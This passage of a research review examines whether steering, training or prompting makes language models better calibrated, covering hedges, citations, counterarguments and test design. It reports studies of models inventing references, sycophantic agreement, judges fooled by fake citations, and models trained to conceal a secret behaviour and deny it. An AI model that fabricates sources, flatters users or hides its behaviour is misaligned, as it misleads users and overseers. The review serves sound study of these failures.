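2. **Predict the error.** A probe, in this case a small neural network, predicts r = y − p for each option. Here p is the model's probability for the option, and y is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong.
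3. **Correct the probabilities.** CORAL subtracts the average predicted error from each prediction and adds the result to p. It then sets negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

In an example from the paper, the predicted errors for four options are 0.30, −0.12, −0.23 and −0.43. If the model had given each option 25%, the corrected probabilities would be about 63%, 24%, 13% and 0%.

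CORAL never changes the model's activations, although Miao and colleagues call the method steering and refer to "activation shifts". It uses the activations to calculate a correction to the output, which they describe in their conference slides as an "additive correction to base probabilities". CORAL's results are therefore evidence about what a probe can extract from a model, not about what adding a steering vector does.

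Compared with ordinary prompting with a few worked examples, CORAL improved accuracy by a relative 10% on average, or about 6 percentage points, and reduced ECE by about 50% across three models and three benchmarks. Most of the accuracy gain came from RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark, where accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points, compared with 0.3 to 3.1 points on the other two. Miao and colleagues trained one probe on questions from RACE and a common-sense benchmark, and another on questions from MMLU. The first probe also helped on benchmarks it had not been trained on. For example, Mistral's accuracy on the science questions in ARC-Challenge rose from 61.9% to 73.5%.

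These gains reflect better choices between options. On RACE, Mistral's ECE barely changed (from 3.2 to 3.1 points), but its accuracy rose from 61.4% to 74.9% and its Brier score improved from 0.197 to 0.156. A uniform change in confidence could not have raised accuracy, because it would leave the model's answers unchanged. It is less clear whether the corrected confidence better separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because Miao and colleagues do not report an AUROC for it.

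When they did alter activations, the benefits disappeared. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that seemed to help accuracy or calibration, and strengthened the top 128. Accuracy fell by 0.12 points and ECE rose by 0.14.

They also tested inference-time intervention, the 2023 method that steers selected attention heads. It was less accurate than ordinary prompting in eight of nine comparisons and only 0.02 points better in the ninth. The original results were much more encouraging. Farina and colleagues recount that the method raised a model's truthfulness from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. But stronger steering made answers less helpful, and it was unclear whether the gains would carry over to other questions.

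### A calibration direction

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, changed activations and lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. They converted the activations at each layer of the small model Phi-2 into answer probabilities, to see what the model would have answered at that layer. Accuracy levelled off at about layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last few layers, as if these layers corrected overconfidence in an answer that earlier layers had already determined.

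To find a direction for this correction, they averaged the changes made by the last three layers:

ĉ = ⅓ Σ (Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁) ÷ ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ₋₁‖, for i = 29, 30 and 31

Aᵢ is the residual stream after layer i. Dividing each change by its length gives the three layers equal weight. Adding ĉ lowered ECE in the later layers. A direction calculated from humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA.

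This result shows that steering can improve calibration, but not that it can improve discrimination. Joshi and colleagues measured accuracy, ECE and the calibration error of the worst bin. Lowering confidence equally on right and wrong answers could improve both calibration measures, as it did when Model A became Model B. Temperature scaling, which also leaves accuracy unchanged, would be a useful comparison. The main text reports no test of random directions, and the direction found in Phi-2 did not work in Mistral or Llama 2.

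### Honesty can improve while knowledge stays the same

Steering can also make a model much more honest without making it more knowledgeable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* used an honesty vector to raise Llama 3.3 70B's score on MASK from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

The researchers built the vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw in some code. They told it either to admit the mistake or to hide it, then found the direction that best separated its activations in the two cases. They tried two methods of applying the vector. Both leave a token's activation unchanged if it is already on the honest side of a boundary. If it is on the dishonest side, one method moves it to a fixed point on the honest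 side. The other reflects it across the boundary, so activations further on the dishonest side move further.

Suppose a model believes the right answer to 60 of 100 questions and a wrong answer to the other 40. Under pressure, it contradicts its belief on 46 questions. If steering reduces this to 19, the model is more honest, but it still believes the same 40 wrong answers. It may even state some of them more openly. If it believed the false dissertation title, for example, an honesty vector would make it more likely to repeat the title when pressed to lie.

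Honesty steering can still help reveal what a model is hiding. The same paper tested models trained to have a secret behaviour and deny it. An investigator using the honesty vector uncovered the behaviour in about 80% to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the steering tool supplied with the original benchmark. The investigator can gain information this way only if the model already has it.

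The fixed-point method, which produced the 81.2% score, also reduced Llama's performance on general capability tests. Ordinary questions often produced activations near the boundary or on its dishonest side, so the method altered those activations too.

### Training a model to express its doubt

Training can give a model feedback on its own right and wrong answers, which a vector based only on wording cannot do. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence p after each answer. The reward was 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model has a chance q of being right, its expected reward is:

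q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The expected reward is highest when p = q, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That maximum is q², so the model also gains from improving its answers.

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, but ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating the base rate as the confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230. The trained model beat that by 0.064, about the margin by which Model C beat Model B, so its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

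Some of that information may have been in the model's stated confidence before training. But Guo and colleagues found that training widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, so it did more than lower the model's confidence in every answer. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

In a second experiment, a model was trained to insert an uncertainty marker while it reasoned. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Adding the marker therefore raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Different rewards would have changed this threshold.

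Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5% after training, probably because the model gave a final answer more often, not because its knowledge improved. It gave one 58.9% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Among finished answers, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after.

The markers became better at identifying errors. Guo and colleagues combined them with a probe to decide when the model should look up more information. Before training, this system caught 128 of 848 wrong answers, and 53.5% of the answers it flagged were wrong. After training, it caught 576 of 653, and 83.2% of flagged answers were wrong. If these percentages refer to the same questions, the system caught more than four times as many errors with about the same number of false alarms (roughly 111 before and 116 after). If the system had only become more ready to flag answers, false alarms would normally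 have increased too, so it must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the probe may account for some of the improvement.

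## Does making a model cite sources or raise counterarguments make it more accurate?

No one seems to have published an experiment that steered a model's activations towards citing more sources or raising more counterarguments and then measured whether its answers were right. The closest experiments changed how often a model's references were correct and how readily it agreed with a user. Most of the other evidence comes from prompting, training or retrieval (giving a model documents to read). Because retrieval supplies new information and a steering vector does not, a benefit from retrieval is only weak evidence that steering would help.

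### A source can exist without supporting the claim

Whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether the model used it are separate questions. For example, a model might write "According to Carnegie Mellon's library catalogue" and then give the wrong dissertation title. The catalogue exists, but it doesn't support the claim, and if the model answered from memory, it didn't use the catalogue either.

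A model can also use a source without citing it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the claims in chatbots' answers were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite.

Whether a model used the source it cites is the hardest property to check, because it depends on what happened inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see which components change the output. When the model had a document to read, whether it cited the document depended heavily on shallow cues, particularly whether the document and the question mentioned the same people or things. The model could therefore cite a document because it looked relevant, whether or not the answer drew on it. The study covered one small model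 and one document at a time.

### More references from the same memory

A steering vector can make a model more likely to start a reference. The model then has to fill in an author, a title and a year, and without a document to consult, it can only write what its training makes probable. This is often the real reference when the paper is famous, but it may be a plausible mixture of real references when the source is an obscure dissertation.

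A prompt can have the same effect. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models questions with and without a request for references. The 3,030 answers to questions without the request contained no formal references. With it, the models produced 69,557, and between 11.4% and 56.8% of each model's references had no good match in three scholarly databases. The request gave the models no documents, only a reason to write references. (The true rates are probably a little lower, because a web search found 8 of 75 supposedly invented references to be real.)

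Asking for more references also makes each one less reliable. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for 5, 10 or 15 references on computer science topics. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, got 55.2% of the titles right in lists of five and 34.4% in lists of fifteen. On average, the longer lists had more right titles than the shorter ones (5.2 compared with 2.8), but also more wrong ones (9.8 compared with 2.2). Across the models, the first two references in a list were the most accurate. A vector that only increased the number of references would probably also make a model draw more on its unreliable memories.

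Chen and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a steering experiment on citations. In Qwen2.5-32B, they found 224 neurons (single units inside the model's layers) whose activity correlated with wrong titles. They multiplied these neurons' activity by a constant while the model wrote references.

| Change to the neurons | Right titles | Right author lists |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 4 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
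| None | 76.3% | 17.5% |
| Switched off | 82.8% | 20.2% |
| Same number of random neurons switched off | 59.9% | 15.3% |

Each condition used about 100 references, so switching the neurons off produced only six or seven more correct titles, which could be chance. The damage from amplifying them is much too large to be chance. Yet 99% of the amplified outputs still had the required format, so a list with almost every title wrong would have looked as complete as the original.

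These figures describe only the references. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the model's other statements became more accurate. They also found no general signal for a bad reference. A probe trained to detect errors in one field of a reference, such as the title, had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on that field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. Correcting a whole reference may therefore take several vectors.

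### Invented references in models without search

Newer models invent fewer references but still invent many. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web access to supply it. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

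Many of the real references also contained errors. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically gave the correct first author and made up the rest. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined less than 3% of the time and invented 13.0%. So Opus 4.8's overall rate was low because it answered less often, and its answers were, if anything, less reliable than Sonnet 4.5's. The comparison is rough because the models did not all receive the same mix of passages.

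### What retrieval changes

A model with web search can copy a link from a page it finds, so most of its sources exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems, mostly from 2025. It counted a link as invented if the link was dead and the Internet Archive had no copy of the page. By this measure, the systems invented 3% to 13% of their links.

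Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse than ordinary search chatbots, inventing 10.7% of their links compared with 4.8%. But there were only two agents, Google's, which invented 13.3%, and OpenAI's, which invented 3.5%. Dead links are also easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program for checking links, the share of dead ones fell below 1%.

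A much bigger problem is that cited pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then used another model to judge whether each cited page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Finding a page on the right topic might be enough to reassure a reader who didn't read it closely.

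Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of links that worked and links that were relevant each stayed above 92%. The method may exaggerate the problem, especially in long reports, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover.

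*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes another audit, a 2025 study of seven models by Wu and colleagues. The cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of the models' responses. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support.

A model may fail to cite a source for a claim it did not invent. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through research systems in which several agents pass notes to each other. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report began with the main agent, which assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes did not support. The rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on a note that had no source or dropping a source that the notes had included, which left readers unable to trace where the information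 came from.

Hirsch and colleagues made two changes that raised the share of supported claims by about 5 points. They told the main agent to avoid information without a source, and they gave it extracts from the original pages instead of other agents' notes. Both changes affect what the agent reads or relies on, which is different from making it cite more often.

Models with access to search don't always use it. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, GPT-5.4-mini could search the web on every request but did so on only 50.3%. When it didn't search, it still wrote substantial answers but without citations, an accurate sign that it hadn't looked anything up. A steering vector that made it cite sources in every answer would remove that sign, and when the model answered without searching, it would have no retrieved page to cite.

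### People vote for citations, relevant or not

Citations can raise trust even when they are random or wrong, and people also tend to prefer answers with more of them. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared two search chatbots' answers. Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.21 in a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how much a difference in some feature changes the odds that an answer wins.

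For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. But training a model on such votes could reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. A difference-of-means vector built from winning and losing answers would have the same weakness.

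### Considering the opposite

The case for counterarguments starts with experiments on people. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people are overconfident because they look mainly for evidence that supports the answer they chose. In their first experiment, people answered general-knowledge questions with two options. Those who listed reasons for and against both options before choosing had confidence that matched their accuracy much better.

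In the second experiment, people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason against it, or one of each. Only writing a reason against the answer improved the match between confidence and accuracy. A model that gives reasons supporting its answer is therefore not doing what helped these people.

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) found a similar effect on biased judgement. People with strong views on capital punishment usually accept studies that support their side and criticise those that don't. Asking them to consider how they would have judged the same study with the opposite result reduced this bias more than asking them to be fair and unbiased. The general request presumably made people want to be fair without telling them how. A vector that only makes a model sound balanced might fail for the same reason.

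The method can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was predictable. Asking people for many ways things could have turned out differently increased the bias, probably because they found it hard to think of so many and took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

People in these experiments had to search their memories for reasons they would otherwise have ignored. Whether a model's counterargument does anything similar depends partly on whether it comes before or after the answer. An objection written before the answer can change it, but one written afterward can only affect later text, such as a confidence figure or a correction. In the dissertation example, the objection comes before the title, so it could in principle have led the model to choose a different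 title.

### Asking a model for objections

Prompting experiments show that looking for objections can make a model abandon right answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems and answer again. On 200 grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two.

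A little arithmetic shows why accurate models are vulnerable. Let a be the model's accuracy before the review, r the share of right answers it replaces with wrong ones, and w the share of wrong answers it corrects. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)w − ar

The review helps only if w ÷ r is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). A model that is right 60% of the time must correct its wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 90% accuracy the ratio must be more than 9, and at GPT-4's 95.5% it must be more than 21. Doubting a wrong answer also isn't enough to correct it. A model that rejects the false dissertation title still has to find the true one, and may invent another.

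The size of this loss may not apply to current models, because GPT-4 is old and developers have since trained models to check their work as they reason. The required ratio still applies, and it rises as models become more accurate.

Asking for alternative answers may improve calibration more than asking for counterarguments. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to give several possible answers with a probability for each, instead of just one. The stated probabilities were often better calibrated as a result. This method is closer to the first experiment by Koriat and colleagues because the model has to name other answers and divide its confidence among them, which it doesn't have to do when it writes a sentence that begins "One could object that".

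### A push towards disagreement also affects true statements

In the steering experiment closest to testing counterarguments, Buchan (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user says. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tested Llama 3 8B on 25 topics, presenting each side as the user's opinion in separate conversations. On matters of taste, the model often agreed with both sides, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats". On settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, it usually agreed only with the true statement.

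Buchan built a difference-of-means vector that pointed from agreement towards disagreement. Adding this vector reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%. But it also reduced agreement by 14% on true statements that had started from a similar rate (about 96%), and by 20% across all the true statements in the settled-facts group.

The model already rejected nearly all the false statements about settled facts, so steering had almost no mistaken agreement to remove and could only make the model less accurate. A test that used only false statements, as tests of sycophancy often do, would have missed this loss of accuracy.

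The model seemed to represent the two kinds of agreement differently. Buchan compared the main directions in which activations varied during sycophantic agreement with those during factual agreement, and most were nearly at right angles to each other. But the vector overlapped with both sets almost equally, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so its geometry doesn't explain why true statements were more resistant. Perhaps the model's factual knowledge counteracted the vector's effect as the model wrote its answer, though Buchan did not test this.

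The prompt made a large difference. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to act as a friend having a casual chat. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the sycophantic statements even without steering, so there was little sycophancy to remove. But the vector, at half its original strength, still cut agreement with true statements from 100% to 70%. Steering a model because it is too agreeable in one setting could therefore make it less accurate in another where it doesn't have that problem.

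This result comes from one small, older model, and the same kind of vector had only a weak effect on Mistral 7B. More selective methods, such as steering individual attention heads, might do better. But a counterargument vector built from answers with and without objections could easily contain the same general push towards disagreement. Researchers would need to test the vector on true statements as well as false ones to find out.

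### False balance on settled questions

Even if the model keeps the right answer, adding an objection can mislead readers through false balance, which means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence overwhelmingly favours one. Uniform steering towards counterarguments would encourage this, because it would push the model just as hard to raise an objection to "vaccines do not cause autism" as to a disputed forecast.

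Readers may not correct for this even when they know where experts stand. In experiments by Derek Koehler (2016), people saw how many economists agreed or disagreed with a statement, and some also read a comment from one economist on each side. On issues where nearly all the economists agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement than people who saw only the numbers did.

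People may still like such answers. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) tested several styles of AI advice on people judging whether claims were true. They most preferred the style that offered alternative framings of the claim. Their accuracy rose by about 10 points with it, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As with citations, a model could earn higher ratings for adding counterarguments whether or not they help.

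A model can avoid false balance by saying how strong an objection is and how many experts accept it. On some settled questions, raising no objection would be better.

### When would a marker carry information?

A citation or a counterargument tells a reader something about an answer only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the other way round. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

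odds of being right, given the marker = overall odds of being right × (share of right answers with the marker ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it gives a supporting citation with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, it cites sources for 48 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so 75% of its cited answers are right. If steering adds a citation to every answer without changing the answers, that share falls to 60%.

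Claims that a source actually supports do seem to be more accurate, though the difference may be modest. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* scored the factuality of claims in ChatGPT's answers. Claims supported by the attached citation averaged 3.47, those supported only by an uncited search result averaged 3.33, and those supported by neither scored lower. The reason may simply be that supporting pages are easier to find for true claims.

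A developer could try to preserve this information by letting the model cite a source only when there is some sign that it is real, such as repetition. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two runs of the same prompt were real, compared with about 58% of all references. Of the references that at least three models gave, 95.6% were real.

A model's activations may also show whether a document supports a piece of text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained linear probes to separate supported text from unsupported text. On news summaries, the best probe for Gemma 2 9B had an F1 score of 0.98. On a set of stories with deliberate contradictions, the same model's score was only 0.70. A probe like this could be used to decide when a model should cite, as Ji and colleagues used semantic entropy to decide when a model should hedge. It would not help a model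 that had no document.

A counterargument is informative only if it is harder to raise against a right answer than against a wrong one. The objection that the false dissertation title sounds like a list of topics fails this test, because the right title, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", sounds rather like one too. An objection that the author's other work from that year was on a different subject would be more useful, if true, because it would be less likely to apply to the right title.

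### Does it help to make an answer checkable?

The best argument for citing sources and raising counterarguments is that both can help people find errors even when the model cannot identify its wrong answers. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in an AI research report should link to specific evidence and be easy to check. By this argument, even an invented reference could be useful, because a reader who fails to find it has a reason to doubt the answer that they would not have had without the reference.

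This benefit doesn't always require retrieval. When Topaz and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 without web access, it named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of its responses. A steering vector that made a good model cite such papers could give readers a real source to read, whether or not the model had used it to form its answer.

But citations help catch errors only if someone checks them. In the real conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, when users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time. That figure excludes people who opened a link or searched elsewhere without saying so, and includes people who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people looked at the citations on about one answer in ten. If readers checked a random tenth of a model's answers and recognised every error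 they saw, they would find about 40 of 400 wrong answers. If the citations also made them more willing to believe the other wrong answers, they could end up worse off than without citations.

Software can check every citation and already finds dead links well, but judging whether a source supports a claim is harder. The automated method that Hirsch and colleagues used agreed with human judges on 76% of 50 test sentences. Automated checks can also raise false alarms. An audit of 50 survey papers on language models reported that 17.0% of their citations led nowhere. After a reader questioned the figure, the auditors re-examined their method and published a correction. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) warns that auditors can mistake their own errors for errors in the literature.

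Counterarguments can also make an answer checkable if they include something specific to look for, unlike a general warning such as "This may be wrong." For example, a model might write, "If the thesis dates from 2002, the university's list for that year should include it." That list could prove the answer wrong, and the reader can look it up without trusting the model.

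## How can a test separate better calibration from more convincing signs of it?

A steered model might hedge more because it has become better at recognising its own mistakes, or only because the steering vector makes hedging more likely. To find out which, researchers need to compare the steered answers with answers that look just as careful but give no extra information about which answers are right. No published steering experiment seems to have made all the necessary comparisons, and the experiments on readers did not use steered models.

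A single protocol could test hedges, citations and counterarguments. It compares five versions of the model's answers, called arms, through a set of measures and an experiment with readers. Researchers have already used random directions, separate tuning data and readers who don't know which arm they are in. Shuffling the markers, matching the steered model's average confidence and running all five arms together are proposals.

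| Arm | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Ask the questions normally | The model already behaved this way |
| Steered | Add the vector | – |
| Random direction | Add random vectors of the same size | Any disturbance would do the same |
| Shifted confidence | Move the unsteered model's confidence up or down until its average matches the steered model's | Steering only changed the average |
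| Shuffled markers | Move the steered model's markers to other questions | Only the number of markers matters, not where they appear |

One random vector is not enough for a comparison, because random vectors differ in their effects. Farina and colleagues used 20 for each comparison. Vectors of equal size can also disturb a model by different amounts, so Dong and colleagues also strengthened random vectors until they changed the answers as much as the real vector did. At that strength, the random vectors either left the criterion unchanged or made the model give the same answer every time.

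### Shifting the unsteered model's confidence

Subtracting a fixed number of points can push some confidence figures below zero. It is safer to shift the log-odds:

log(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) + k

Here p is the original confidence and p′ is the shifted one. The researcher picks the k that makes the average shifted confidence equal to the steered model's average. With k = −1, for example, 90% becomes 77% and 60% becomes 36%. Confidences of exactly 100% must first be lowered slightly, say to 99.5%, because their log-odds are infinite.

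The shift keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot change AUROC. If this arm improves ECE and the Brier score as much as steering does, steering's improvements on those metrics are not evidence that the steered model recognises its errors better. A stricter version would use Platt scaling, which can also stretch or compress the confidence levels.

Each arm of the test needs a confidence figure, so the researcher should ask for one straight after each answer. If the vector changes only the wording, a separate model can convert the hedges into figures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with Llama 4 Maverick, which consistently gave phrases like "almost certain" higher figures than phrases like "unlikely". That ordering is enough for AUROC, but ECE and the Brier score also depend on the exact figures, and readers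 disagree about which figure a phrase stands for.

### Shuffling the markers

Suppose a steered model answers 500 questions from an easy subject and 500 from a hard one. In the easy subject, it gets 400 right and hedges 60 answers. In the hard subject, it gets 200 right and hedges 300. The table shows where the hedges fall, and where they would fall on average after two kinds of shuffle.

| | As the model placed them | Shuffled within each subject | Shuffled across all questions |
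|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges on the 600 right answers | 120 | 168 | 216 |
| Hedges on the 400 wrong answers | 240 | 192 | 144 |
| AUROC, judged from the hedges | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Shuffling the hedges across all questions removes all the information in them. Shuffling them only within each subject leaves an AUROC of 0.60, because the model still hedges more in the hard subject. Half of the apparent skill therefore comes from knowing which subject is hard, which tells nothing new to a reader who already knows that models are bad at dissertation titles.

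If shuffling changes nothing, the markers carry no information about individual answers. This always happens when a vector adds the same hedge to every answer. When hedging varies between answers, a program can repeat the shuffle thousands of times to show what chance would produce. Here, about 95% of shuffles across all questions would put between 129 and 159 hedges on wrong answers, so chance cannot plausibly explain the model's 240.

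Researchers can easily move hedges between answers, but citations and counterarguments usually fit only one question. A library catalogue entry for a dissertation would look absurd in an answer about rivers, and readers might reject the answer for that reason alone. Ding and colleagues' random citations had this problem. To test only the effect of where citations appear, a researcher could prepare two versions of each steered answer, one with its citation and one without, and shuffle which answers appear with their citations. The same method works for counterarguments.

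The closest published experiment on hedges is by Poelitz and colleagues. Its model-driven hedges appeared on right and wrong moves almost at random, but they still followed the model's own uncertainty, so they were not deliberately shuffled.

### Rules from eyewitness research

Researchers should first record the model's confidence with its initial answer, before it receives a user's reaction, a search result or a grade. They can then ask "Are you sure?" and record the new figure separately, as police should when a witness grows more certain before the trial.

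The test should also include questions with no true answer, which serve as target-absent lineups. These could be multiple-choice questions with no right option, or requests for the title of a dissertation by someone who never wrote one. The right response is to decline or to point out the problem. Suppose an unsteered model declines 30% of these questions and 10% of ordinary ones, and a steered model declines 60% and 31%. d′ is about 0.75 in both cases, so steering has only made the model more likely to decline both kinds of question. Researchers should report the results for these questions separately, because they decide how many to include.

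A plot should show accuracy and the number of answers at each level of confidence, and it should count every error. Accuracy can be misleading at a level with few answers. If a model gets 40 of 50 right, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way.

Researchers should also report results separately by difficulty, which they can measure beforehand by having the unsteered model attempt each question many times. They should vary what makes a question hard, because a model's uncertainty may rise with one kind of difficulty but not another. When Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions in their puzzle game vaguer, the error rate rose from 0% to 77%, and the AI's uncertainty rose as well. When they added pieces that looked like the right one, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the AI's uncertainty barely changed. If the AI hedged according to this uncertainty, it would warn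 people about vague instructions but not about lookalike pieces. A false dissertation title that resembles the real one may have the same effect as a lookalike piece.

### Automated judges respond to the markers

Four measures describe the model's performance: right answers as a share of all questions, the number of abstentions, the parts of the Brier score, and AUROC. All except the number of abstentions depend on deciding which answers are right. Researchers often have another language model decide, and a hedge in the answer can change its decision. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five such judges a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, sometimes with a hedge added. One judge, GPT-4o, marked 1,000 answers by GPT-4, 844 of which were right. Adding hedges cut the share of right answers it accepted from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share of wrong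 answers it accepted from 17.9% to 11.4%.

These figures imply that GPT-4o would mark 81% of the answers right without hedges and 64% with them, although 84% are right in both versions. So a vector that only added hedges would appear to lower the model's accuracy by 17 points. Hedges hardly affected human graders, whose verdicts on 100 answers in each version were correct 87.3% of the time without hedges and 87.0% with them. Among the model judges, Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of the right answers without hedges and only 47.8% with them, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more with hedges.

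Newer judges seem to be misled less by hedging than by invented citations. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between a right answer and a wrong one. In one test, they made the wrong answer assertive and hedged the right one. In another, they added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

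| Judge | Assertive wrong answer, hedged right answer | Invented citations on the wrong answer | Invented citations, with a warning to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% | 74.8% |

With invented citations, Gemma did no better than guessing. Warning the judges about this bias reduced it but did not remove it. Asking them to review their own verdicts helped less. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes this way, compared with 62 when it had a warning from the start. It typically recognised that the citation was fake, yet still concluded that its verdict was unbiased.

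The pattern depends on the task and the judge. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and added citations or assertive wording to the worse one. Citations reversed 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts, and assertive wording reversed 5.9%. Assertive wording reversed 68.4% for Prometheus 7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Citations may have been more misleading in Yin and colleagues' test because its questions came from TruthfulQA, where many wrong answers are popular misconceptions that a citation could make more believable.

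Citations can also mislead models about true statements. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) combined true and false claims with real and invented citations. Both kinds of citation raised hallucination rates in the seven models they tested. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim.

### A description of careful checking can make a judge stricter

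A model that raises counterarguments may also describe how it dealt with them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such descriptions affect automated judges. Five models judged whether restaurant recommendations met a user's requirements, such as good food, good service and a low price. Half of the recommendations failed one requirement, and the judge could always see a customer review that revealed the failure. Some recommendations also came with a procedural trace, a step-by-step account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked each requirement.

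The judges caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, with or without a trace. But they rejected 60% of the good ones when the trace was detailed, compared with 39% when there was none, so overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Their criterion moved clearly towards rejection. Their sensitivity did not fall (d′ was 2.42 without a trace and 2.66 with a detailed one), although it is hard to measure precisely when a judge catches nearly every error.

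Part of the problem was that the reviews did not say which restaurant they described. With the most detailed trace, Qwen3-Next 80B rejected 96% of the good recommendations. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, the figure fell to 65%. The two Claude models in the study changed much less. Qwen's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so it could not be used to spot these mistakes.

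If a vector made a model write more about the objections it had considered, a judge like Qwen might mark more of the model's correct answers wrong. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that steering had made the model worse.

### Grading without the markers

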